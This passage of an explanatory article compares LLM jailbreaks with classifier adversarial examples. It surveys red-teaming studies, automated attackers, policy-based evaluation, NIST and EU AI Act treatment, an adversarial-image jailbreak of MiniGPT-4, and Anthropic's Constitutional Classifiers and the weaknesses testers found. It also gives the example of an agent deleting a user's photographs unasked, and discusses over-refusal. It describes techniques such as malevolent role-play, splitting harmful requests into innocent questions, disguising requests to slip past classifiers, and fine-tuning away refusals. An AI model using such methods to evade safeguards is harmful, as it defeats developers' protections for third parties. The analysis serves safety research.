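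People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, which makes the ratings less reliable. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to a yes or a no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating.

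Many of the attacks were also alike. About 50 people made 80 per cent of them. The workers were paid by the task, and some saved time by reusing one request for insults with different words filled in. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on computer programs. Staff who tested the models informally got harmful replies by asking them to play a malevolent character, a method that does not appear in the workers' data. When a worker asked how to build a bomb, the researchers could not be sure that the worker knew enough about explosives to judge the answer.

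### Experts, crowds and programs

Research on the subject grew quickly after these studies. A chart by Lin and colleagues shows one paper in February 2022, one in August 2022 and 57 in February 2024. Developers also took up red teaming, using experts, crowds and language models as attackers.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six early exercises, including the two from 2022, and found that the type of team strongly affected what it tested. Experts in fields such as law, medicine or national security had few limits on their time and sometimes worked with versions of a model that had no safeguards. Two of the companies reported testing for six or seven months before release. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and mostly looked for harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated ones may have gone untested.

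A program can try far more inputs than a person can. Lin and colleagues treat automated red teaming as a search through possible prompts, but criticize its results for often lacking variety. They suggest having people discover a new kind of attack by trial and error, then using a program to explore variations on it. Programs can also use gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do.

Red teaming has also become a commercial product. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, offers a managed service to large customers and refers others to Promptfoo, an open-source program that generates adversarial test cases. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot can use such a program to test the finished application, including the firm's own additions to the underlying model, which the model's developer could not have tested.

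### Testing against a policy instead of a list

Many evaluations still use a fixed list of forbidden requests. Hu's team, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, object that no list can include every risk and that someone has to revise it whenever the policy changes. Developers may also train a model to refuse the listed requests, which improves its refusal rate but may not make it safer against anything else. Hu and colleagues propose giving the attacker the policy itself. An attack then succeeds if the reply breaks any part of a category like "violent crimes", rather than only if the model does a particular thing, such as explaining how to make a bomb.

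They tested this with the 14 categories of Llama Guard's policy. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, read the description of a category and wrote 20,000 prompts intended to make another model violate it. The researchers gave it no known jailbreak methods to copy. The target, a small Llama 3.1 model, answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as successful only if Llama Guard judged all five answers unsafe.

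Since the attacker could now choose its own topics, a success rate by itself no longer meant much. An attacker could get a high one by repeating a single trick, as Gopher had done with invisibility. Hu and colleagues therefore added three measures. The first is coverage, the share of categories in which the attacker does well:

Coverage = (1/P) · Σₚ 1[success rate for category p > 10%]

P is the number of categories, here 14, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts in each category. Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages. To calculate it, the team trained a small language model on real messages and compared how well it predicted real messages and the generated prompts. A score near 1 means it predicted both about equally well.

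The table compares the original attacker with two versions that the team trained further on its own results.

| Attacker | Coverage (%) | Average success rate (%) | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.3 | 21.1 | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 92.9 | 56.2 | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 85.9 | 48.4 | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training the second version of the attacker for success raised its coverage from nine categories to 13, although the training used only the original nine. The attacker had evidently learned something general about getting past the model's training, but its prompts became less varied and less natural. The third version did better than the original on every measure, but succeeded less often than the second. The best version for a developer depends on the purpose, because diverse attacks make better training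 data, while natural ones give a better estimate of how often the model will misbehave with real users.

The same method looks much stronger on HarmBench, a fixed list of 200 harmful behaviours. It succeeded on every behaviour against a small Llama 3 model and on 99.5 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the attacker had 30 attempts at each behaviour and needed only one harmful reply. The HarmBench figures therefore measure whether a persistent attacker can ever get a forbidden answer, while the policy test measures how easily the model breaks its rules. These models were old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026. Hu and colleagues tried some reasoning models on HarmBench but left out proprietary ones such as GPT-5, partly because of the cost and partly because their other safeguards could have confused the results.

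They also tested the effect of a developer's response by training the target, over two rounds, to refuse the attacks they had found. The original attacker's success rate fell from 21.1 to 13.7 per cent. The success rate of an attacker they retrained after each round fell from 48.4 to 39.4 per cent, so it kept most of its advantage over the original.

Testing against a policy avoids the gaps in a list but makes judging harder. It is fairly easy to check whether a reply contains bomb instructions, but harder to check whether it is defamatory. Llama Guard has to classify a reply as defamatory or not without investigating the facts, and the test counts whatever it classifies as a violation.

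### Failures that nobody asked for

All of these attackers wanted the model to break a rule, but developers also want to know how it behaves when users don't. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests for this. It contains a few scenarios for as many of the *Model Spec*'s statements as possible, and checks whether models behave as OpenAI intends. The statements cover much more than dangerous requests. For example, OpenAI does not want a model to lecture a user who wants to sell tobacco.

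OpenAI reports that its newer models follow its rules better than its older ones do. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging the older models by rules written after they were trained. The company chose the rules, wrote the tests and graded its own models, so an independent audit would be better evidence. But because the rules are public, outsiders can at least dispute the grades.

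This sort of testing matters more when a model can act as well as talk. The *Model Spec* tells models that carry out tasks to avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, and to keep their actions in proportion to the task. Suppose a user asks such a model to free some space on his computer, and it deletes his family photographs without being asked to. No attacker is involved, so to find the problem in advance, a tester has to set up a computer with photographs on it, make an ordinary request and watch what happens.

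Researchers disagree about whether to call this red teaming. *STAR* (2024) adopts a broad definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which includes any structured search for harmful capabilities or outputs. The paper adds that red teaming is adversarial because the tester intends to produce bad behaviour, and that this intent distinguishes it from innocuous use. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) also separates red teaming from traditional evaluations of trustworthiness and bias. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a tester can play an innocent user while trying to make a model fail. For example, the model that wrote test questions for the Gopher chatbot was used to find offensive replies, even when it generated a question about the chatbot's favourite song.

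### Security theatre

In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to test eight language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted. The challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that this should be called red teaming. A red team in computer security imitates a real attack, whereas typing prompts into a chatbot is closer to a stress test, in which engineers push a program until it fails.

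The objection is also practical, because if red teaming means prompting, a company can red-team its model without ever checking whether someone could steal it. A thief who copies a model can bypass all the developer's controls. Prompting also does little to reveal whether someone has tampered with the training data, and it can't test the many AI systems that don't take written instructions. CSET acknowledges that some companies do test for such attacks. Google's red team tries to steal models and plant hidden triggers in them, and NVIDIA's looks at the whole development process.

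Feffer and colleagues think more broadly that red teaming, as companies and officials describe it in public, comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition left open which failures a team should look for, who should be on the team and what should happen to the results. Of the six exercises they examined, all from 2022 and 2023, only three led to any published examples of harmful output, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers usually said so little about their remedies that outsiders could not tell whether the problems had been fixed.

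They also surveyed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms almost everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. They consider this a poor use of effort. They count bomb-making instructions among the disputed harms because similar information is available in encyclopaedias. But a test can be useful even if the text it produces is not dangerous. If a developer has trained a model to refuse such requests and a tester gets an answer anyway, the training has failed, and it may also fail for requests that matter more.

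Defenders of red teaming reply that it was never meant to measure safety. OpenAI tells developers to use evaluations to measure whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming to see how it handles hostile or unexpected inputs. Feffer's own case studies support part of this reply, because in all six, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. At Anthropic, for example, earlier tests with fixed prompts had found that showing a model examples of good behaviour made it much less toxic. When Ganguli and colleagues let people attack that version freely in 2022, it was no harder to break than the model without the examples, so a developer who had relied on the fixed prompts would have thought it safer than it was.

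This is a convincing defence of red teaming as a way to find problems, but it doesn't justify a company citing red teaming as proof of safety. A crowdworker who breaks a model in half an hour has shown that it has a weakness, but if the crowdworker fails, a more skilled attacker with a month might still succeed. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to report which version of the model the team tested, what kind of attacker the team imitated, whether it had a real attacker's time and computing power, and who is responsible for fixing what it found. They also point out that a company's own team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while an outside team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

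## How the two problems differ by definition

A formula for jailbreaks can use the same notation as the one for adversarial examples. The classifier's attacker starts from an input x with true label y and looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The language model's attacker looks for any input x such that

J(x, f(x)) = 1

Here f(x) is the model's reply, and J is the judge, a person or model that returns 1 if the reply breaks the developer's policy and 0 if it doesn't. The judge needs the request as well as the reply, because some rules, such as OpenAI's on insults, depend on both. Testers often look for one particular behaviour from a list like HarmBench's. This changes what the judge checks for, but the attacker can still send any x.

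The symbol f(x) also stands for different things in the two formulas. A classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. A language model's output is a probability distribution over replies of any length (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*), so the same input may get a refusal once and a forbidden answer the next time. If an input gets a forbidden answer in 2 per cent of attempts, someone who sends it 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of getting at least one. Anyone who claims that a model resists jailbreaks therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker had.

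| | Adversarial example | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An input x with a known label y | A forbidden behaviour, or only the policy |
| Standard for failure | The true label | The developer's rule, applied by a judge |
| Which outputs are failures | Depends on the input | Meant to be the same for every input |
| Limit on the input | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Usually none |
| What the model must be able to do | Nothing, since any error will do | Produce the harmful content, if the jailbreak is to do harm |
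| Attacker who can retrain the model | Makes the problem trivial | A real threat when the weights are public |
| Useless model that no attack can change | Always answers "cat" | Always refuses |

### A true label or a developer's rule

The correct label for a photograph of a panda is "panda", whatever the company running the classifier decides. But a language model's developer can change what counts as a jailbreak by changing its policy. If the developer decided to let its model explain how to cut down a stop sign, a prompt that used to count as a jailbreak for getting that explanation would become an ordinary request, even though the model had not changed.

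Because developers choose different rules, the same test may measure different things on different models. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of copyright. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, but some developers never restricted their models from doing so, and those models may copy text or code when nobody is attacking them. If the benchmark reports only a total, a poor score may reflect the developer's choice of rules as well as the model's weakness under attack. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each kind of harm separately, which makes the scores easier to interpret. People would still disagree about what is harmful, partly because their cultures and personal values differ.

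Spam and hate speech do not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Whether a shop's weekly newsletter is spam depends on whether the recipient signed up for it, and on how the mail provider's rules treat people who signed up and forgot. A newspaper may quote a slur in a report on a trial, and platforms may differ on whether to allow it. Filters for both learn from examples that people have labelled using such rules, so the "true label" is also somebody's policy. Yet the prize offer padded with "agenda" and "minutes" is a standard adversarial example.

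A spam offer padded to get past a filter is still spam, because the spammer starts from a clear case and leaves intact whatever made it clear. Any sensible rule that covers the original offer also covers the padded one, so nobody has to consult the rule again. In a jailbreak, the model writes a new text, and a judge has to apply the rule to that text after every attempt. The difference is therefore partly one of degree. Spam labels and verdicts on a chatbot both depend on rules made by people, but the filter's testers can apply them once, in advance, to a fixed set of messages, while the chatbot's testers have to keep applying them to texts nobody has seen before, including borderline ones.

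### Why the budget disappears

Every label is right for some input, so nobody can tell from a classifier's answer alone whether it has made a mistake. The answer "dog," for example, is wrong only if the picture shows something else. In Rando and colleagues' terms, the property the defender wants is input-dependent. This is the reason for the perturbation budget, which is meant to keep the right answer fixed when the attacker changes the input.

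A ban on bomb instructions is input-independent, because the model should not produce them whatever the user types. Changing the request does not make the instructions acceptable, so testers have no reason to limit how much an attacker changes it, or to require him to start from an original request. The attacker may send a story, a string of gibberish or a very long document, and researchers have found successful attacks of each kind.

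Without a budget, researchers also lose a useful check on their experiments. An attacker with an unlimited budget must be able to beat any classifier that uses more than one label, since he can swap the picture for one that gets a different label. If a defence seems to survive unlimited changes, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that researchers used this check to find faulty evaluations of image classifiers, but that it does not carry over to language models. An attacker is not guaranteed to find an input that makes a particular model give bomb instructions. When an unlimited attack fails, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. In 2025 the search was often poor, because people were still better at jailbreaking models than automatic attacks were.

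Researchers could bring back a limit on what the attacker can change. Rando and colleagues mention restricting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length, or to a limited number of changes to a sentence. This would make attacks and defences easier to compare, but the right answer could still change within a limit of twenty words, and a real attacker could ignore the limit. Rando and colleagues still favour such narrow problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, arguing that researchers who can't make progress on a well-defined problem are unlikely to make progress on a vague one. They think looser definitions are acceptable when the aim is to expose a real danger.

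However, only part of an actual policy is input-independent, because many of OpenAI's rules are defaults that depend on the conversation. An attacker can then describe a situation in which the reply would be appropriate, as early ChatGPT users did when they claimed to be researchers. If the policy had made an exception for such research, the model would have been right to help the honest users and wrong to help the liars, though it might have written the same text for both. The right answer would then depend on the input and on facts that the model could not check. The budget removed this difficulty for classifiers, but defenders face it under these rules because they have no budget to rely on.

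### Errors and abilities

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier only has to make it wrong, which is easier if the classifier is bad. But a harmful jailbreak requires a model that is capable of the harmful task. A model that gets chemistry wrong can't produce working instructions for an explosive, whatever the user types.

A model needs little knowledge to break its policy. It can write insults, for example, and a judge may count a confident but useless recipe as a violation. Schwinn and colleagues describe a grey area between refusals and harmful replies, which includes answers that comply with the request but are wrong. Counting violations can show how well the safety training holds up, but by itself it is poor evidence of how much damage the model could do.

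Developers can also try to remove information about a topic, such as biological weapons, from a trained language model, a process called machine unlearning. If this worked, a jailbreak could not extract that information. Rando and colleagues describe two obstacles. The dangerous information overlaps with ordinary virology, which the developer may want to keep, and a model that no longer produces some piece of information may still contain it, as several studies have found. There is no comparable remedy for a classifier, because removing information about pandas would only make it misclassify them more often.

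For the same reason, a jailbreak becomes more serious as models improve. Attacks might succeed equally often against two models, but the more capable one gives the attacker better help. Rando and colleagues warn that attacks which rarely succeed may matter a great deal once models are capable enough. The risk can therefore rise if a few attacks still get through, even though developers often say that newer models are harder to attack. Their claim may be true of typical attacks.

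### Attackers who retrain the model

An attacker who can retrain an image classifier doesn't need adversarial examples because, as Rando and colleagues remark, he can train it further until its accuracy is low. Researchers on adversarial examples therefore assume that even the strongest attacker can read the weights but not change them. This assumption is sensible because the classifier usually protects somebody else. A spammer wants his message to pass the recipient's filter, so ruining a copy of the filter on his own computer wouldn't help him.

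A language model's user may only need a copy on his own computer. If the developer has published the weights, the user can download them and fine-tune the model, training it a little more on examples of his choice, until it stops refusing. He can also prune it by removing some of its weights. He doesn't need to preserve the model's other abilities as long as it still gives him the information he wants. The developer meant the restrictions to apply to the user, but the user now controls the model that contains them.

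Vassilev and colleagues call this attack "fine-tuning circumvention". It requires what they call model control, the ability to change the model's weights. An attacker may get some of this control even when the weights are secret, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models through a public service. In their account of classifiers, by contrast, an attacker uses model control to plant a fault in a model that other people will rely on.

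Some researchers have tried to build language models that resist fine-tuning. Rando and colleagues point out that this goal is hard even to define. Anyone who has the weights can edit them, so the most a defender can hope for is that no edit will teach the model something dangerous while leaving it useful. Both danger and usefulness are difficult to measure. Testing such a defence is also harder than testing one against image attacks, because the attack must search over the model's weights, which are often a thousand times as numerous as an image's pixel values. The tester must also choose many more settings for the attack, and a poor choice can make a weak defence appear strong.

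### "Cat" and refusal

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly stable. Schwinn and colleagues define robustness in terms of stability, as the largest change in the output that an attacker can cause:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

C(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of x, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. Here δ* is a change in the output, not in the picture. For the classifier that labels every picture "cat", δ* is zero for every picture and every budget. On CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of pictures in its ten categories, this classifier is 10 per cent accurate with or without an attack. The usual measure of robust accuracy detects this failure because it compares the answers with the true labels.

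A language model that refuses every request is never jailbroken, so its attack success rate on any list of forbidden requests is 0 per cent, the same as an ideal model's. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a separate set of harmless requests and has to decide what belongs in it. Rando and colleagues observe that choosing these requests is difficult for a general-purpose assistant, because people use it for an open-ended range of tasks and disagree about which answers are useful. A classifier has one task, so a tester can measure both its usefulness and its robustness with a single set of labelled pictures.

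In principle the policy could do the same for a chatbot. OpenAI's rules count needless refusal as a fault, so a judge who applied all of them would answer 1 when the model refused to explain how to "kill a python process". A model that always refused would then break its policy most of the time. But tests like HarmBench apply only the prohibitions, so they reward a model for refusing.

### Asking a model to repeat something

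Suppose a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it. If the model does, a judge who looks only at the reply will answer 1, because the reply contains forbidden material. Rando and colleagues call this a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. The user learns nothing from the model because he already had the text.

For classifiers, the perturbation budget rules out replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Jailbreak researchers have no agreed rule to exclude replies that only repeat harmful text from the request, and such a rule would be hard to write. It could require the reply to contain dangerous information that was not in the request, but a user might supply nine steps of a recipe and ask for the tenth, or supply all ten and ask which one is wrong. A short correction could then help the user more than a complete recipe that the model had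 made up.

Getting a model to repeat the user's own words is a poor attack only when the danger lies in the information, which the user already has. If the policy forbids the model to write racial abuse, a screenshot of the model's output may embarrass the developer even though the user dictated every word. Whether this should count as a successful jailbreak depends on whether the rule is meant to prevent harm or to protect the developer's reputation.

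### Outputs that are never allowed

Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples. Rando and colleagues explain the argument with the example of an image classifier that must label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" but must never give that label to a picture of a cat. The defender can't simply forbid the label, because it is sometimes correct. A language model, however, never needs to give instructions for building explosives, so the defender only has to keep them out of the model's output, and can check that output without working out what the user intended.

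The argument has some force, because a language model's defender has an option that a classifier's defender doesn't. A program that screens replies can block every reply on one forbidden topic without affecting most users, and it matters little if it occasionally blocks a harmless one. A classifier that never output the label "guacamole" would fail on every picture of guacamole.

The usual reply is that the forbidden answer can be spread across several responses. Rando and colleagues cite work by Glukhov and colleagues on splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. In the stop sign example, someone could piece together the forbidden answer by asking separately what road signs are made of, which saws cut that material, and when a particular street is quiet. A builder, a hobbyist and a parent might each ask one of these questions.

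To prevent this, the developer could make the model refuse the parts as well, but then it would also refuse the builder, the hobbyist and the parent. The screening program could instead look at whole conversations, but the attacker could then spread the questions over several accounts or different companies' models. Whether an output should be banned therefore depends on what else the user has been told, so the output is no longer forbidden "regardless of context". Even a complete answer can take many forms, and a developer who promises that it will never appear has to recognise all of them.

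Splitting works well against rules that restrict knowledge, because a person can put the pieces together. It doesn't suit rules about the text itself, since several polite sentences don't add up to an insult. The attacker must also know which questions to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. The "never allowed" argument is therefore strongest for offensive text and for attackers who know little, and weakest for an expert who is missing a few details.

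Some recent defences look for patterns in a language model's internal activity that signal forbidden behaviour, however the request is worded. Rando and colleagues warn that later attacks defeated similar methods for detecting adversarial images, and they cite early evidence that the newer defences can also be beaten.

### Where NIST draws the line

The March 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps both problems in one field but treats predictive AI, which includes classifiers, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It sorts attacks on predictive systems by the attacker's goal: to stop others from using the system (availability breakdown), to make it perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker (integrity violation), or to extract private information (privacy compromise). Adversarial examples are a means to an integrity violation, and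 the taxonomy lists them under "evasion".

Attackers of generative systems have the same three goals and a fourth, "misuse enablement", which means getting around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. These restrictions include safety training and the instructions that an application's designer puts before the user's messages. Vassilev's slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025) distinguish integrity violations, which cause incorrect output, from misuse, which circumvents the owner's restrictions.

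The definition of misuse mentions no correct answer and does not specify what the owner has forbidden. Vassilev and colleagues justify leaving this unspecified on the grounds that the same techniques often work against restrictions on many kinds of misuse. In the notation above, they classify attacks on the condition J(x, f(x)) = 1 without fixing J. Misuse also differs in who suffers. A spammer's victim is the person who relies on the filter, whereas a jailbroken chatbot gives its user what he wants, and the possible victims are other people whom the restriction was meant to protect.

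NIST does not follow this division everywhere. Vassilev and colleagues include an attack on chatbots among the adversarial examples for text in the part on predictive AI. The attack replaces a forbidden word with a drawing of it made from keyboard characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain version may answer this one. They argue that the chatbot should have treated the two prompts alike because they have the same meaning. They therefore describe a jailbreak as an adversarial example in which refusal remains the right answer. NIST's online summary also lists evasion among the attacks on generative systems, although the taxonomy's index has no evasion heading for those systems.

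Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy in ordinary use, from their NIST taxonomy. But their glossary defines red teaming as structured testing that may look for any undesirable behaviour, foreseen or not. A red team could have reported the Gopher chatbot for giving out a hospital's telephone number as its own, although this was not an attack by NIST's definition.

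### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the two subjects in separate articles that apply to different companies. Article 15 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, education or border control. Paragraph 5, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The same paragraph also lists poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality.

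The word "mistake" implies a right answer, as the classifier formula does. Paragraph 5 also covers "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses, which fits a spammer better than a chatbot's own customer. The law treats such attacks as cybersecurity, while the preceding paragraph deals with unintended faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Nolte et al., explains that machine-learning researchers tend to call both subjects robustness and distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. The paper compares the two articles with the technical literature and finds shortcomings in the provisions.

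Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do damage on a large scale, for example to public health or security. They must evaluate their models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Article 55 requires an activity, as a developer's own red-teaming programme does, whereas Article 15 names a type of input that a system should withstand. Neither passage mentions jailbreaks. A provider could find some in its adversarial testing, but its duty is to look for serious risks, and a jailbreak that only makes the model produce an insult would hardly be one.

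The two articles also apply from different dates. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems a year later, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it days before the deadline. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. An unofficial guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the duties for general-purpose models still apply and lists no change to the wording of either article.

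In October 2026, the duty to test the most powerful general-purpose models is in force, but the duty to protect high-risk systems against adversarial examples, a much older problem, will not apply for more than a year. Some products could eventually fall under both. If an employer ranks job applicants with a program built on a large language model, the model's provider may have to test the model under Article 55, and the program's provider may have to protect the program under Article 15 against an applicant who words his CV to raise his score.

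## Cases that fall between the two

A job applicant who words his CV to fool a screening program causes a wrong prediction, even if the program is built on a chatbot. Other attacks are harder to classify. The table covers five kinds that researchers have studied.

| Case | Attacker | Whose standard is broken | Was a prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered picture makes a chatbot stop refusing | The user | The developer's | No |
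| A forbidden answer gets past a screening program | The user | The developer's | Yes, the screening program's |
| Text hidden in an email redirects an assistant | The email's sender | The user's | Only loosely: the model treated data as an instruction |
| A misleading text gets the wrong verdict from a grader or moderator | The text's author | That of whoever relies on the verdict | Yes |
| A weak opponent beats a champion Go program | The opponent | The rules of Go | Yes, the program misjudged its moves |

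### A picture that stops a chatbot refusing

In 2023, Qi and colleagues used PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers, to alter a photograph of a panda by up to 16/255 per colour value. They showed it to MiniGPT-4, an open model that accepts both pictures and text, along with requests that the model normally refused. The model still refused most of the time when shown the original photograph, but it usually complied when shown the altered one, even when asked for help with a murder. Two other open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, gave similar results.

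The failure was in the text of the model's reply, and it counts as a failure only under the developer's policy. The model was not asked what the picture showed, and it may have recognised the panda correctly. Qi and colleagues describe this kind of failure as going beyond "mere misclassification".

PGD needs a specific target output because it has to calculate how far the model is from producing it. "Any reply that breaks the policy" is too vague, so the team chose 66 derogatory sentences and searched for a picture that made the model more likely to write them. The picture also led the model to answer requests about murder, which none of the 66 sentences concerned. Qi and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising its input without changing its weights. On this view, the picture had the same effect as retraining the model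 on a few examples of unrestricted behaviour. A formula was enough to make the picture, but measuring how well it worked required human judgement, so the researchers sampled 100 replies to each request and sorted them by hand.

The team also ran the attack from random noise, with no perturbation budget. A budget has little purpose here because the user altered the picture himself and has no one to hide the change from. It would matter if a stranger had made the picture and an honest user had uploaded it without noticing anything odd, but then the user would be the victim.

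An attacker can choose from far more inputs with a picture than with text. A picture that takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible versions, compared with 10¹²⁸ for 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000. The same attack with text took about 12 times as much computation.

The altered panda is a jailbreak made with the tools for making adversarial examples. It is not itself an adversarial example under the narrow definition, which requires a wrong prediction. An attack's method is therefore a poor guide to which problem it belongs to.

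### A model behind a classifier

Many developers now put a safeguard classifier around their language model, so an attacker has to get past both. Write g(x, f(x)) = 1 if the classifier blocks the reply and 0 if it lets it through. With J as the judge of whether a reply breaks the policy, the attacker needs an input x such that

J(x, f(x)) = 1 and g(x, f(x)) = 0

The first condition defines a jailbreak. When the second holds, the classifier is wrong, since its task is to block whatever breaks the policy. The developer's rule serves as the true label, as a mail provider's definition of spam does for a spam filter. If g always agreed with J, no input could meet both conditions.

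*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence of this kind built at Anthropic. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. The team trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so it can stop the model in mid-sentence.

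The paper covers two versions of the system, and its best-known figures do not all describe the same one. Human participants attacked only the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Participants tried to make the prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave, though nine showed it answering more than six.

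Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a full answer at each step, the chance of getting full answers to ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a partial answer is useless, so it probably overstates the protection.

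The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The team then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons, using many more examples of harmless content. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests with techniques left out of its training, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. But the human testers had not attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of testing are not evidence that it was secure.

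One apparent universal jailbreak against the prototype was due to a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply. Strictly, then, an attacker has to get past the whole system, which usually but not always requires a wrong prediction by the classifier.

### What the attacker has to preserve

The researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with neither safety training nor classifiers. Such a model should answer almost anything, but only about 16 per cent of the prompts produced a harmful answer by the team's standard. Safety training reduced this to 14 per cent, an input classifier to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together to 0.5 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think the 16 per cent figure was low because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. This is like trying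 to fool an image classifier by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

An attacker facing a safeguard classifier is therefore less free than an ordinary jailbreaker. His request and the reply must look harmless to the classifier, but the reply must still contain the dangerous information, just as malware must get past a detector and still do its damage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how much two disguises reduced a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, but 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. Researchers set ε in advance, but nobody sets the limit that this loss of accuracy places on attackers. The loss also varies from one disguise to another, so attackers may find one that reduces accuracy less.

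### What the successors report

Cunningham and colleagues also retested the older design. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 serious weaknesses. Four were universal jailbreaks that got answers to every target question with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave. These four took an average of 27 hours to find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation, although Sharma and colleagues had reported no universal jailbreaks.

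The old design was weak partly because separate classifiers read the request and the reply, and some replies look harmless until one knows the request. The new design judges the two together. To save money, a linear classifier first screens every exchange, using numbers the language model has already computed while writing its reply. Only about 5.5 per cent of traffic goes to a larger classifier. The whole system adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running the model and refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

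The new design is clearly less expensive to run, but it is less certain that it is more secure. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed between three and four weaknesses on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of revealing one or none. Participants in the bounty programme for an intermediate version also found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Most of the fall in refusals also came before the new design, since the retested version of the old one refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic.

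FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has since compared models from several companies. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, combining public techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200, though attackers with unpublished techniques might do better.

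### A jailbreak that may do no harm

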